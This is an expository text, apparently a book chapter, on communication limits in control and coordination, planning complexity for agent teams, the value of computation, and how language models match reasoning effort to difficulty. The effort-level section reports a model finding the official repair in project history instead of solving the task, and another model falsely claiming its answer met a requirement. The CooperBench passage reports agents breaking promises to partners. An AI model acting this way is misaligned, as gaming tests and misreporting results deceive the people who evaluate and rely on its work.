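In the two-bit game, the team needs to communicate only once. A controller that keeps an unstable system steady needs information continually. Suppose a sensor measures how far a machine is from its target and sends messages to a controller, which can push the machine back. The error x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ − uₜ + wₜ

where a is the factor by which the error grows if nobody intervenes, u is the controller's push and w is a small, unpredictable disturbance. How much does the sensor have to send?

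Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval of length L. The sensor sends one of M possible symbols, which divides the interval into at most M pieces. At least one piece has a length of L/M or more. The error then grows by the factor a, which stretches that piece to at least aL/M. The controller's push can move the piece but can't shrink it. After n steps, the controller can therefore face an interval of length at least

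(a/M)ⁿ · L

If M is smaller than a, the interval grows without limit. If M equals a, the disturbance still makes the interval a little longer at every step, so M must be greater than a. A message of b bits can be any of 2ᵇ symbols, so the sensor must send more than log₂ a bits per step, a result known as the data-rate theorem.

With a = 3, log₂ a is about 1.58. One bit gives two symbols, so the controller's uncertainty grows by half at each step and is about 58 times as large after ten steps. Two bits are enough to keep the error bounded. Suppose the disturbance is never more than 1 in either direction and the error starts between −4 and 4. The sensor reports which quarter of this range contains the error, and the controller acts as if the error were in the middle of that quarter, so it is wrong by at most 1. The next step triples this to at most 3, the disturbance adds at most 1, and the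 new error is again between −4 and 4. With three bits, the same method can keep the error between −1.6 and 1.6.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that if the sensor sends one symbol per step, the smallest number of distinct symbols that suffices is ⌊*a*⌋ + 1, where *a* is the factor by which the state grows each step. For *a* = 3 this is four symbols, or two bits. If message length can vary, the average can be lower. Five bits over three steps give 32 combinations, which is more than the growth factor of 27 over those steps, but three bits over two steps give 8, which is less than the growth factor of 9.

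Kostina and colleagues allow disturbances with no upper limit without needing extra symbols. Such disturbances would eventually push the error outside any fixed range, so the sensor occasionally reports whether the error is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the sensor and controller search ever larger ranges until they find it. A fixed delay in the messages doesn't raise the minimum number of symbols either. For a system with several independent directions, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* gives the general formula, which adds up the logarithms for the directions in which errors grow.

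For example, growth factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 require about 1.58 + 0.58 = 2.17 bits per step, because the shrinking direction adds none. According to the same 2019 paper, various researchers proved versions of the theorem under different assumptions about the system and the controller.

Exceptions arise when the disturbance has a special pattern. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give the example of a system with a = 4 and a disturbance that is always 1 or −1. The sensor only has to report which value occurred, so one bit is enough, although log₂ 4 is 2.

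Unreliable channels are a more serious complication. With a = 3 and four symbols, the system stays stable if one message in five goes missing at regular intervals. But if the channel loses each message at random with probability 0.2, a run of k losses has probability 0.2ᵏ and multiplies the squared error by 9ᵏ. The product is 1.8ᵏ, so the average squared error grows without limit, however many bits each message carries. Sahai and Mitter conclude that Shannon's capacity, the standard measure of a noisy channel, overstates how useful the channel is for control, because it measures how much information gets through if the receiver can wait, which a controller can't do for long.

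### Planning for a team

Even when a good joint plan exists, the team or its designer still has to find it. The standard model of this problem is the decentralised POMDP. It has states, transition probabilities and rewards like an ordinary POMDP, but the transitions and rewards depend on the actions of all the agents. After each step, every agent receives its own observation. A local policy assigns an action to each history of one agent's observations, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. The agents share the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. The two-bit game is a very small decentralised POMDP.

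Bernstein and colleagues showed that planning for two or more agents is NEXP-complete by starting from a tiling problem. The input is a list of tile types, rules for which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically, and a number n. The question is whether an n × n grid can be tiled within the rules, with a specified tile in the top left corner. Because n takes few digits to write, a short input can specify an enormous grid. If n is 2²⁰, the grid has about 1.1 trillion squares.

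The reduction turns this into a problem for two agents who answer questions about the grid:

1. The environment picks two squares at random by tossing coins. It shows the first agent only the position of the first square, and the second agent only the position of the second.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
3. The agents lose one point if their answers show that they aren't using the same valid tiling. They must name the same tile if the squares are the same, name tiles that fit together if the squares are neighbours, and name the right tile for the corner. Otherwise they get 0.

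If a valid tiling exists, both agents can answer from it and never lose a point. Conversely, if they never lose a point, their answers must come from the same valid tiling, because any violation would lose them a point on some pair of squares. So the best expected reward is 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists. The agents must be separated because a single agent that saw both squares could pick two tiles that fit together without having a tiling for the rest of the grid.

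The decentralised POMDP must also be small for the reduction to be quick. The environment reveals the positions one bit at a time, alternating between the two squares, so they can be compared along the way. Its state only has to record whether the positions are the same, neighbours or neither. For the grid with a trillion squares, this takes 80 coin tosses and a modest number of states.

Unlike most hardness results for a single agent, this one doesn't depend on a conjecture, because P and NEXP are known to differ. The proof that they differ resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A machine with exponential time can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own code and output the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that no polynomial-time program can solve. Planning for two agents is at least as hard as that problem. Bernstein and colleagues say that the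 worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps.

This result is about the worst case among problems of unlimited size, and it concerns how hard it is to find the best plan, not how hard it is to follow one. If the valid tilings are as regular as a chessboard, each agent needs only a line of code to follow the plan. But if small, fast programs were always enough, one could describe a solution by writing down two such programs and check it by asking whether any pair of squares makes them fail. This would put all of NEXP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which specialists do not expect. So some optimal joint plans are probably impossible to follow with limited memory and time, though this conclusion rests on a conjecture.

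### What messages change

Agents in a decentralised POMDP may be unable to communicate. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) examines how much easier planning becomes when they can. Its running example is two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail.

If sending messages carries no penalty and the messages together reveal the whole state, the robots should report their positions at every step. They then act like a single agent that controls two bodies, and planning means solving a Markov decision process, which is P-complete.

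If sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is as hard as it is without messages. The penalty may be so large that the best plan never sends any, so a method that handled every penalty would also have to solve the problem without communication. Agents can also communicate through their actions, for example when one robot infers from the other's position where to meet. General problems that allow this remain NEXP-complete.

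The structure of the task matters more than whether the robots can send messages. Suppose neither robot's moves or observations affect the other's, and their combined observations reveal the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein show that each robot then needs to consider only its current position and the time, instead of its full history of observations. With 100 positions and 10 steps, a local policy has about 1,000 entries instead of one for each of 10²⁰ histories.

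| Type of problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| General, no messages | NEXP-complete |
| General, costly messages | as hard as with no messages |
| Free messages that reveal the whole state | P-complete |
| Robots that don't affect each other, with or without costly messages | NP-complete |
| Robots that don't affect each other, no messages, one meeting place, every move costs the same | P-complete |

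The last case is easy because each robot can simply take the quickest route to the meeting place.

Goldman and Zilberstein also ask what agents should say. If all messages carry the same penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, an agent never needs to send more than its latest observation. Promises, instructions and feedback can't improve on this, although they may make a good plan easier to find. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, sending only part of an observation, such as one of two coordinates, can be better.

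### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Dividing information among agents can also change the form of the best rule. Control engineers often study problems in which the state changes linearly, the disturbances are normally distributed and the penalties are quadratic. If one controller makes all the decisions and remembers everything it has observed, some linear rule, in which each action is a weighted sum of the observations, is always optimal. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem of this kind with two controllers in which no linear rule is optimal.

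A trolley sits on a track at a random distance from a zero mark, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The first worker sees exactly where it is and may push it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance pushed. The second worker then reads its position from a gauge with a standard error of 1 metre and moves it without penalty. A final penalty equals the square of the trolley's remaining distance from the mark. If the second worker could see what the first one sees, the total penalty would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could move the trolley exactly to the mark.

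With split information, there are two obvious linear strategies. The first worker can push the trolley to zero, at an average cost of 0.04 × 25 = 1, or leave it alone, in which case the gauge's error leaves an average cost of 25/26, or about 0.96. The best linear rules improve on 25/26 only in the third decimal place.

A nonlinear rule does much better. The first worker pushes the trolley to +5 if it starts on the right and to −5 if it starts on the left. These pushes have an average cost of about 0.40. The second worker can then almost always tell from the gauge which of the two positions the trolley is in, so there is almost no further cost. If the workers agree on more than two positions, the cost falls further, and numerical searches have found rules with a cost of about 0.17.

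The first worker's push is useful partly as a message, because it puts the trolley where the second worker can identify its position despite the faulty gauge. A linear rule can't do this because it leaves the possible positions spread continuously along the track.

Linear rules don't always fail when information is split. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) restates Witsenhausen's theorem that his nonlinear rules outperform linear ones as the penalty for pushing approaches zero. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) claims to have found exactly where the change occurs. According to this paper, the best pair of rules is linear and essentially unique above a critical penalty, which depends on the spread, while below it every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear. The paper appeared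 in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

Although the boundary is settled, nobody has a formula for the best nonlinear rules. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports that the optimal rules have jumps for the values used here, the most studied ones. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the 1980s that a version with finitely many positions is NP-complete.

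In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) argue that the example is relevant beyond normal distributions and controllers that cannot communicate directly. They show that with bounded disturbances, rules that move the state to a set of fixed points can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. They also argue that the main difficulty remains if the controllers have a separate communication channel. A perfect, instant channel would remove the difficulty, but real channels are neither perfect nor instant.

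### The coordinated attack problem

Two allied armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Is there a procedure that guarantees the armies never attack separately, and that leads to an attack if enough messengers get through?

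Two generals want to attack only together, and the second will attack only after learning that the first wants to. If they can communicate only by messages that may be lost, no procedure can lead them to attack under these conditions. If some procedures worked, one of them would need the fewest delivered messages to produce an attack. The general who sends the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then also attack if the message is lost, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure needed the fewest. A procedure that needs no messages also fails, because the second general would attack without knowing that the first wants to.

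Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed the coordinated attack problem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When the first messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan. When a confirmation returns, the first general knows that the second knows. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge, so no finite number of deliveries produces common knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, and that agents can't gain it over a channel that may lose any message.

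Two generals whose messengers may be lost cannot be certain of attacking together, but expected utility theory does not require certainty. Suppose a joint attack has a utility of 1, a lone attack has a utility of -10, and each messenger independently gets through half the time. If the first general sends ten messengers and attacks, and the second attacks if at least one arrives, the chance of a lone attack is 1 in 1,024. The plan has an expected utility of about 0.99, compared with 0 for staying in camp.

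Sending more messengers doesn't help if an enemy can choose which ones to stop. Even then, the generals can limit the risk by randomising. Suppose they exchange messages for 100 rounds. The first general secretly picks a random number from 1 to 100 and includes it in every message. Both generals start at level 0. Every message also gives the sender's level, and the receiver then moves to one level above the sender's, unless already there. At the end, each general attacks if their level is at least the secret number.

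The two levels never differ by more than 1, so the generals act differently only if the secret number equals the higher level. The chance of this is at most 1 in 100 if the enemy can't read the messages. If every message arrives, both generals reach level 100 and are certain to attack. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch proved in 1992 that no procedure can do much better, so halving the risk takes about twice as many rounds.

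### Agreement after a short conversation

Two agents who only want to agree on a probability need much less communication. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesian agents start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. He did not show how long it would take them to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson proved that they can approximately agree after a short conversation, even if each has a huge amount of private information.

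The simplest method is for the agents to take turns announcing their current estimates. Suppose Alice announces p, and Bob takes this into account and arrives at q. Bob now knows p as well as his own evidence, so over all the situations in which Alice would announce p, the average of q is p. It follows that

average of q² = average of p² + average of (q − p)²

If Bob still disagrees with Alice by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of all situations, the average square of the estimate rises by at least δε². For a quantity between 0 and 1, this average can rise by at most ¼ in total. So they can make at most 1/(4δε²) announcements before they agree to within ε, except in a fraction δ of situations. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 250 announcements. The limit doesn't depend on how much either agent knows. Exact estimates could take unlimited bits to write down, but Aaronson also shows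 that, for a fixed δ, on the order of 1/ε² bits are enough.

The result assumes honest agents, a reliable channel and a shared prior. Updating on each other's announcements may also take a lot of computation. Aaronson describes a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate such a conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a million.

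Agreement is also a weaker goal than pooling information. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and want to know whether the bits match. Both assign probability ½ to a match, so they agree immediately, although together they have enough information to be certain. To act well, they may have to exchange the evidence itself, and Aaronson's result does not limit how long that takes.

### Teams of language models

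Language-model agents can easily send each other text, usually over a reliable channel. If they communicated perfectly, a team would do at least as well as one agent with all the information, as long as that information fits into each model's context window. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, teams of these agents often did much worse.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado gave groups of agents 65 decision tasks in which the facts known to everyone pointed to a wrong option. Each agent also had private facts, and the group could identify the right option only by combining them. Across 15 models, the groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent. Neither different prompts nor longer discussions removed the problem, and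 larger groups did worse.

The agents could have written out every private fact in their first messages, so the channel did not limit them. That would have been close to the policy that Goldman and Zilberstein proved optimal when every message carries the same penalty. Instead, the agents tended to discuss the shared facts and settle on an answer before stating the private ones. A fixed rule that every agent must first list what it knows might remove much of the shortfall in performance.

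*CooperBench* (2026), by Arpandeep Khatua, Hao Zhu and colleagues, tested pairs of agents on more than 600 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the features could conflict. On average, the pairs' success rates were about 30 per cent lower than those of a single agent that built both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not make the pairs more successful overall. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents sometimes failed to do what they had promised. More bandwidth would not fix unreliable promises, because a promise helps a partner plan only if the agent keeps it.

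Team structure also affects performance. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that don't exchange messages, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that all talk to each other, and a hybrid of the last two. They tested 180 combinations of structure, model and task, with the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily, teams with a coordinator scored 80.9 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

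The fixed budget helps to explain the difference. Agents that use tokens for messages have fewer left for the task, so messaging is worthwhile only if the agents can do useful work in parallel. The researchers also estimated that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams without messages but only 4.4 in teams with a coordinator, where the coordinator could catch some of them.

Much stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Better models may communicate better, but they may also have less need for a team. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems, adding teammates tended to help little or make the results worse.

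## Deciding how long to think

An agent that cannot finish a calculation has to stop at some point and act. A chess player with two hours for 40 moves can spend half an hour on one difficult position, but then has less time for the other 39. The statistician I. J. Good proposed treating thinking as another of the agent's actions, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

### The value of a computation

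According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in limiting both. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes how he applied this idea to chess in 1968, proposing that a program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much each is likely to improve its move. The general version is his type II rationality, in which an agent maximises the expected utility of its final choice minus the expected loss of utility from the thinking that led to it.

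This makes it possible to put a number on a single computation c. Let μᵢ be the expected utility of option i given what the agent has worked out so far, and μᵢ′ its expected utility once the agent has the result of c. The value of computation is then

VOC(c) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − cost(c)

where E averages over the results that c might have. This version assumes that the agent acts straight after c. The full definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives, lets the agent go on computing and counts the benefits and costs of whatever follows.

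Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth 10 with probability ¼ and 3 otherwise. On average B is worth 4.75, so an agent that acts now takes A and gets 5. The agent may already have all the facts about B and only need to do a calculation to find out whether B is worth 10 or 3. If it does the calculation, it takes B a quarter of the time and A otherwise, which gives ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25 on average. This is 1.25 more than it gets by acting now, so the calculation is worth doing if it reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1.25.

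The agent gains from the calculation only when the result changes its choice. If B could be worth at most 4.9, the calculation would be useless, however uncertain the agent was about B, because no result would lead it to choose B.

Leaving aside the time and computation it uses, the gain from further thinking can never be negative, because an agent that learns nothing useful can still take the option it would have taken anyway. The corresponding rule about evidence is that a Bayesian should never turn down free information, which Wheeler calls Good's Principle in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. On this view, the only good reason to stop thinking is the time and computation that continuing would take.

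### Looking one step ahead

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the formula into a stopping rule. The agent estimates the value of each computation it could do next, assuming it will act immediately afterwards. It performs the computation with the highest estimated value and repeats this until no estimate is above zero, then acts. Russell and Wefald used this kind of reasoning to control the search of a program that plays the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

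The one-step rule fails when two calculations are useful only together. Suppose A is still worth 5, but B is worth 8 if two separate calculations both come out well and 0 otherwise. Each has probability ½ of coming out well and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. One good result raises the expected value of B from 2 to 4, which is still less than 5, so neither calculation alone can change the choice. Under the one-step rule, each calculation therefore has a value of −0.2, and the agent chooses A without doing either. A better plan is to do the first calculation and, if it comes out well, the second. The agent then gets 8 one time in four and 5 otherwise, which averages 5.75, or 5.45 after subtracting an average of 0.3 for the calculations.

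Hay and colleagues formulate the full problem as a Markov decision process in which a state is the list of results so far. In each state, the agent can run another computation, which reduces its utility by c, or stop and receive the expected utility of the option that then looks best. Hay and colleagues also prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop.

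They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by c, the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the example with A and B, knowing everything is worth 1.25, so if c were 0.1, the best policy would perform at most 12.5 computations on average.

A single run of simulations can last much longer than average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds with probability either ⅓ or ⅔, and the agent can simulate the uncertain option, with each simulation slightly reducing its utility. If the simulated successes and failures are level, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too, however many simulations it has already run. When the best policy is to continue until successes or failures lead by two, each pair of simulations leaves them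 level with probability 4/9 (the paper has ⅓, apparently by mistake), and about one run in 3,300 is still undecided after 20 simulations. The simulations can therefore reduce the agent's utility by more than the decision was worth, though not on average.

Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable in general (*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, 2018), but some reasoning about what to compute can still be better than none. Hay and colleagues tested a compromise that looks many steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. With 25 options, it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

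They also changed how a strong Go program of the time chose which first moves to simulate and when to stop. On a 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulated games per move, the altered program won 64 per cent of its games against the original. Its estimates of the value of a simulation were rough upper bounds, so a program can benefit from reasoning about its own computations even if that reasoning is not optimal.

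### Choosing a program and paying for it

Good's approach takes computations one at a time. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, have the agent choose a whole program instead. The agent picks a Turing machine M, which reads an input t and outputs an action. Each machine and input have a complexity, which can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of choosing M is

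EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where the sum runs over states of the world s and inputs t, O is the machine's output, C is its complexity and u is the agent's utility. The only change from the usual formula is that utility can depend on C.

In their main example, someone without a computer has to decide whether a number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. Suppose the number is as likely to be prime as not, so a guess wins nothing on average. If the number is 91, the person only has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is well worth doing to win $999 more than by passing. For a 12-digit number, there may be 78,498 primes to try. At one a minute, that would take nearly eight weeks without sleep, so most people should pass. It may be better still to check a few small divisors quickly, answer "not prime" if one of them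 works, and pass otherwise.

The same model can explain why people ignore late evidence. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and each clue points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The agent scores 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.02 for each clue it reads. The best policy is to stop once one side leads by three clues. The agent is then right 93 per cent of the time and reads 6.4 clues on average, for a net score of 0.80. The one-step rule would stop after a single clue, because one more could at most produce a tie, and would score 0.68.

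Two agents with this policy can disagree even when the same evidence is available to both. Suppose one starts out leaning towards "true" by the equivalent of one clue, and the other leans towards "false" by the same amount. Two clues for "true" arrive, followed by four for "false". The first agent reaches a lead of three after two clues, so it stops reading and concludes "true". The second reads all six and concludes "false". Each agent's policy makes sense given the effort of reading, although the first agent misses four of the six clues.

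Halpern and Pass apply similar reasoning to a study of Harvard professors by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. When the university offered new health plans, long-serving professors were much less likely than new professors to choose them. Someone who is fairly happy with their plan may reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the trouble.

Their last example is a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. An agent that has time for only 2²⁰ tries should be willing to pay almost the full $1,000,000 for the first 20 digits, because they raise its chance of success from about one in a million to certainty. At one try per second, 2²⁰ tries would take 12 days, while all 2⁴⁰ combinations would take about 35,000 years. The usual calculation values the digits at nothing, because they do not change the probability of any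 secret and an agent that could try combinations instantly would open the safe without them.

### Why the model needs impossible states

No consistent description of the world makes 91 prime, so an agent that obeyed the laws of probability would already be certain that it isn't. The best program for such an agent would print "not prime" without checking, because dividing by 7 would use time and computation with no benefit. Ordinary decision theory therefore can't explain why anyone would do arithmetic before choosing.

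Halpern and Pass solve this by including states in which mathematical falsehoods hold. Someone who hasn't checked whether 91 is prime may give probability ½ to states in which it is. Dividing by 7 eliminates those states, just as an observation eliminates ordinary possibilities, so the division can have a positive value. A program's output and running time on a given input are also mathematical facts that the agent may be wrong about, so they too vary from state to state.

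These states are close to what Hacking called personal possibilities in his reply to Savage, and they have the same weakness. The model allows an agent to be unsure whether 91 is prime but doesn't specify how unsure it should be. An agent that thought every calculation would take a century could pass on every question and still maximise expected utility given its beliefs.

The agent must also assign probabilities to how much computation each program will use and how good its answers will be. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that working out these probabilities also takes computation.

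### The regress

If choosing well takes effort, so does choosing how to choose. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the problem as a regress of higher-order decisions that arises when models of rational choice take cognitive limits into account. One can set out the argument like this:

1. An agent chooses rationally only if it uses the best available method of choosing, with the method's cost included.
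2. To use the best method, the agent must compare the methods and choose one.
3. This comparison is another choice, with a cost that the agent has to pay before it can act, so premises 1 and 2 apply to it as well.
4. However many comparisons the agent has made, the next one could still overturn the result.
5. A finite agent cannot go through an endless series of comparisons.

It follows that no finite agent chooses rationally. This would be a particular problem for Good, because it suggests that his improved standard is as impossible to meet as the one it replaced.

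Premise 4 is necessary because an endless series can be harmless. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that it is absurd to say every intelligent act needs intelligent planning first, because the planning would need planning too, without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress is not necessarily absurd. Common knowledge, for example, has infinitely many levels, but game theorists use it without contradiction. Mongin's test is whether the series settles, meaning that every level beyond some point leads to the same decision.

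The total cost of deciding can similarly stay finite over infinitely many levels. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to do the calculation about option B, which gains 1.25 and costs 0.5, for a net gain of 0.75. If deciding whether to do it costs 0.1, deciding whether to decide costs 0.02, and each further level costs a fifth of the one before, the infinite series adds only 0.125. The calculation would still be worth doing after subtracting the cost of every level. If every level cost 0.1, eight levels would cost 0.8, more than the net gain.

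Mongin gives an example in which choosing how to decide leads to an infinite regress. A firm wants to choose its output given the current wage, and programs cost more the more different outputs they can recommend. The firm needs the answer for only one wage, so a program that always prints that answer would be cheaper than one that finds the best output for every possible wage. But choosing the right single-answer program for each wage again takes a flexible rule, so the same argument applies at the next level, and so on. Mongin concludes that in some circumstances it is positively irrational to optimise. This example only weakly supports that conclusion, because the firm can produce the same output at every level, and only the way it arrives at that output changes.

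### Three replies

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) denies premise 4 by showing that the series does settle if it goes on long enough. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that depends on a hard calculation, such as $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Trying the calculation first is a third option. The agent may not know how hard the calculation is, so finding that out is another option, and so on. Lipman looks for a complete set of options, one that already contains every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options in the set.

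Infinitely many levels are generally not enough to reach such a set, because a procedure could use a computation from each level in turn, and no single level would contain that procedure. Lipman therefore continues the series with transfinite numbers, which extend counting past infinity. He proves that the series eventually reaches a complete set if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The limit can be extremely high, but without one there are always more possible computations than the set can contain.

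A theorist uses this series to describe the agent's options and beliefs in full, but the agent never has to think through it. The theorist then assumes that the agent takes the option that seems best to it. Lipman argues that no other assumption makes sense, since an agent that thought another option was better would have taken that one. This answers Savage's worry that allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox. But the assumption gives the agent little guidance, because the option that seems best to it may be a very bad one.

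A simpler reply is that an agent can stop deliberating by a fixed rule that takes little computation, such as "spend one-fortieth of your time on each move". On this view, premise 2 is false because an agent can use a good method without first comparing it with others. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends expected utility similarly. The principle requires agents to choose acts that maximise expected utility, but not to calculate the expected utility of every act first. Bounded optimality also avoids premise 2, because it assesses the program an agent runs instead of how the agent came to run it.

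This reply explains how an agent can stop, but not which rules are good. An agent that always acts on its first thought also follows a fixed rule that takes little computation. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin notes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and says the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there. Simon's satisficing had the same gap, because it didn't determine where to set the aspiration level.

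Learning the stopping rule beforehand partly fills the gap. Premise 3, that the agent makes the comparison before each act, then no longer holds. If the agent uses 1,000 units to compare rules once and then makes 100,000 similar decisions, the comparison adds only 0.01 units to each. Hay and colleagues did this for their Go program. They played calibration games with different thresholds for when another simulation was worth running, chose one that worked well, and kept it fixed during play.

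Choosing how to learn can start the regress again, so the agent, its designer or evolution has to begin with some method that nobody has compared with all the others. This seems to matter little when the agent gets enough practice, since even a poor learning method can then find a good stopping rule. But practice helps only with decisions that resemble earlier ones. For a problem unlike any it has met before, the agent has to rely on a fixed rule, which may be unsuitable.

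### How well language models match effort to difficulty

Language models can write more or less reasoning before they answer, so the same problem arises for them. Small open models often handle it badly. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) reports an experiment on 165 practical multi-step tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Phi-4-reasoning hit its token limit on 164 of them, compared with 75 for Qwen3.5-4B and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best accuracy was 12.12 per cent. Most of these tasks were probably too hard for the models, in which case the best policy would have been to give up early.

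Many providers of larger models let the user choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high. The user has to guess the value of computation before the model has attempted the task. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that the user may not learn this value afterwards either. If a model succeeds at high effort, the user still can't tell whether low effort would have been enough.

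Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on the same mathematics problems, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. They looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task, partly because each repair took an average of 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7, and the model reread a growing history on each call. At higher effort levels, the models did not reduce their effort on easy tasks to the amount they used at the low level.

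Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every reasoning level, a little reasoning before each step greatly reduced the number of steps. The model made 21.5 calls on average with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings, but not always. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at its "extra high" setting that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high". This is weak evidence that too much thinking does harm, because each task ran only once per setting. On a separate set of tasks, each run four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

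Some of the apparent benefit of effort also came from finding the answer instead of working it out. In the original software test, the project's history could contain the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at the highest effort level. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the highest level fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

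Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably choose the right effort level from a task's description. It worked better to start at the lowest level, check the result, and move to the highest level only if the check failed. For every model and benchmark, this rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. If high effort costs 4.5 times as much as low effort and checking is free, the rule saves money on average whenever low effort succeeds more than 22 per cent of the time.

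Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, tested a similar policy for deciding how much of a software project to read. Their agent estimates which files a task requires, makes the change, and reads more only if a test fails. On 121 simulated edits, it succeeded every time, as did the most thorough policy, but it cost 85 per cent less and opened 92 per cent fewer files. It was also 16 per cent cheaper than another policy that adapted its reading to the task. The simulation assumed that every policy could make the edit once it had the right files, so these figures measure wasted reading, not the performance of any real agent. When Yin and Feng tried the policies with GPT-4o, an older model, on a real software library, they found the same kind of waste but less of it.

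Both policies decide how much effort to spend only after checking a low-effort attempt, so they depend on a reliable check. Programming tasks often come with tests, but many other tasks do not, and a model's own checking is not always a good substitute. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but that answer failed the external test. The answer from the low-effort run passed.

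## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

Good's type II rationality requires an agent to find the best computations for each decision, and that search also takes time. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by judging the whole program that the agent runs. The time the program spends deciding what to compute counts against it, because that work runs on the same machine as the rest of the program.

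### Bounded optimality

Let L be the set of programs that can run on a machine M. The designer doesn't know exactly which environment the agent will meet, so each possible environment E has a probability p(E). Running a program l in an environment produces a history of the world, and U is the utility of that history. The program's score is its average utility:

V(l, M) = Σ_E p(E) · U(the history that l produces on M in E)

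A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher score:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L} V(l, M)

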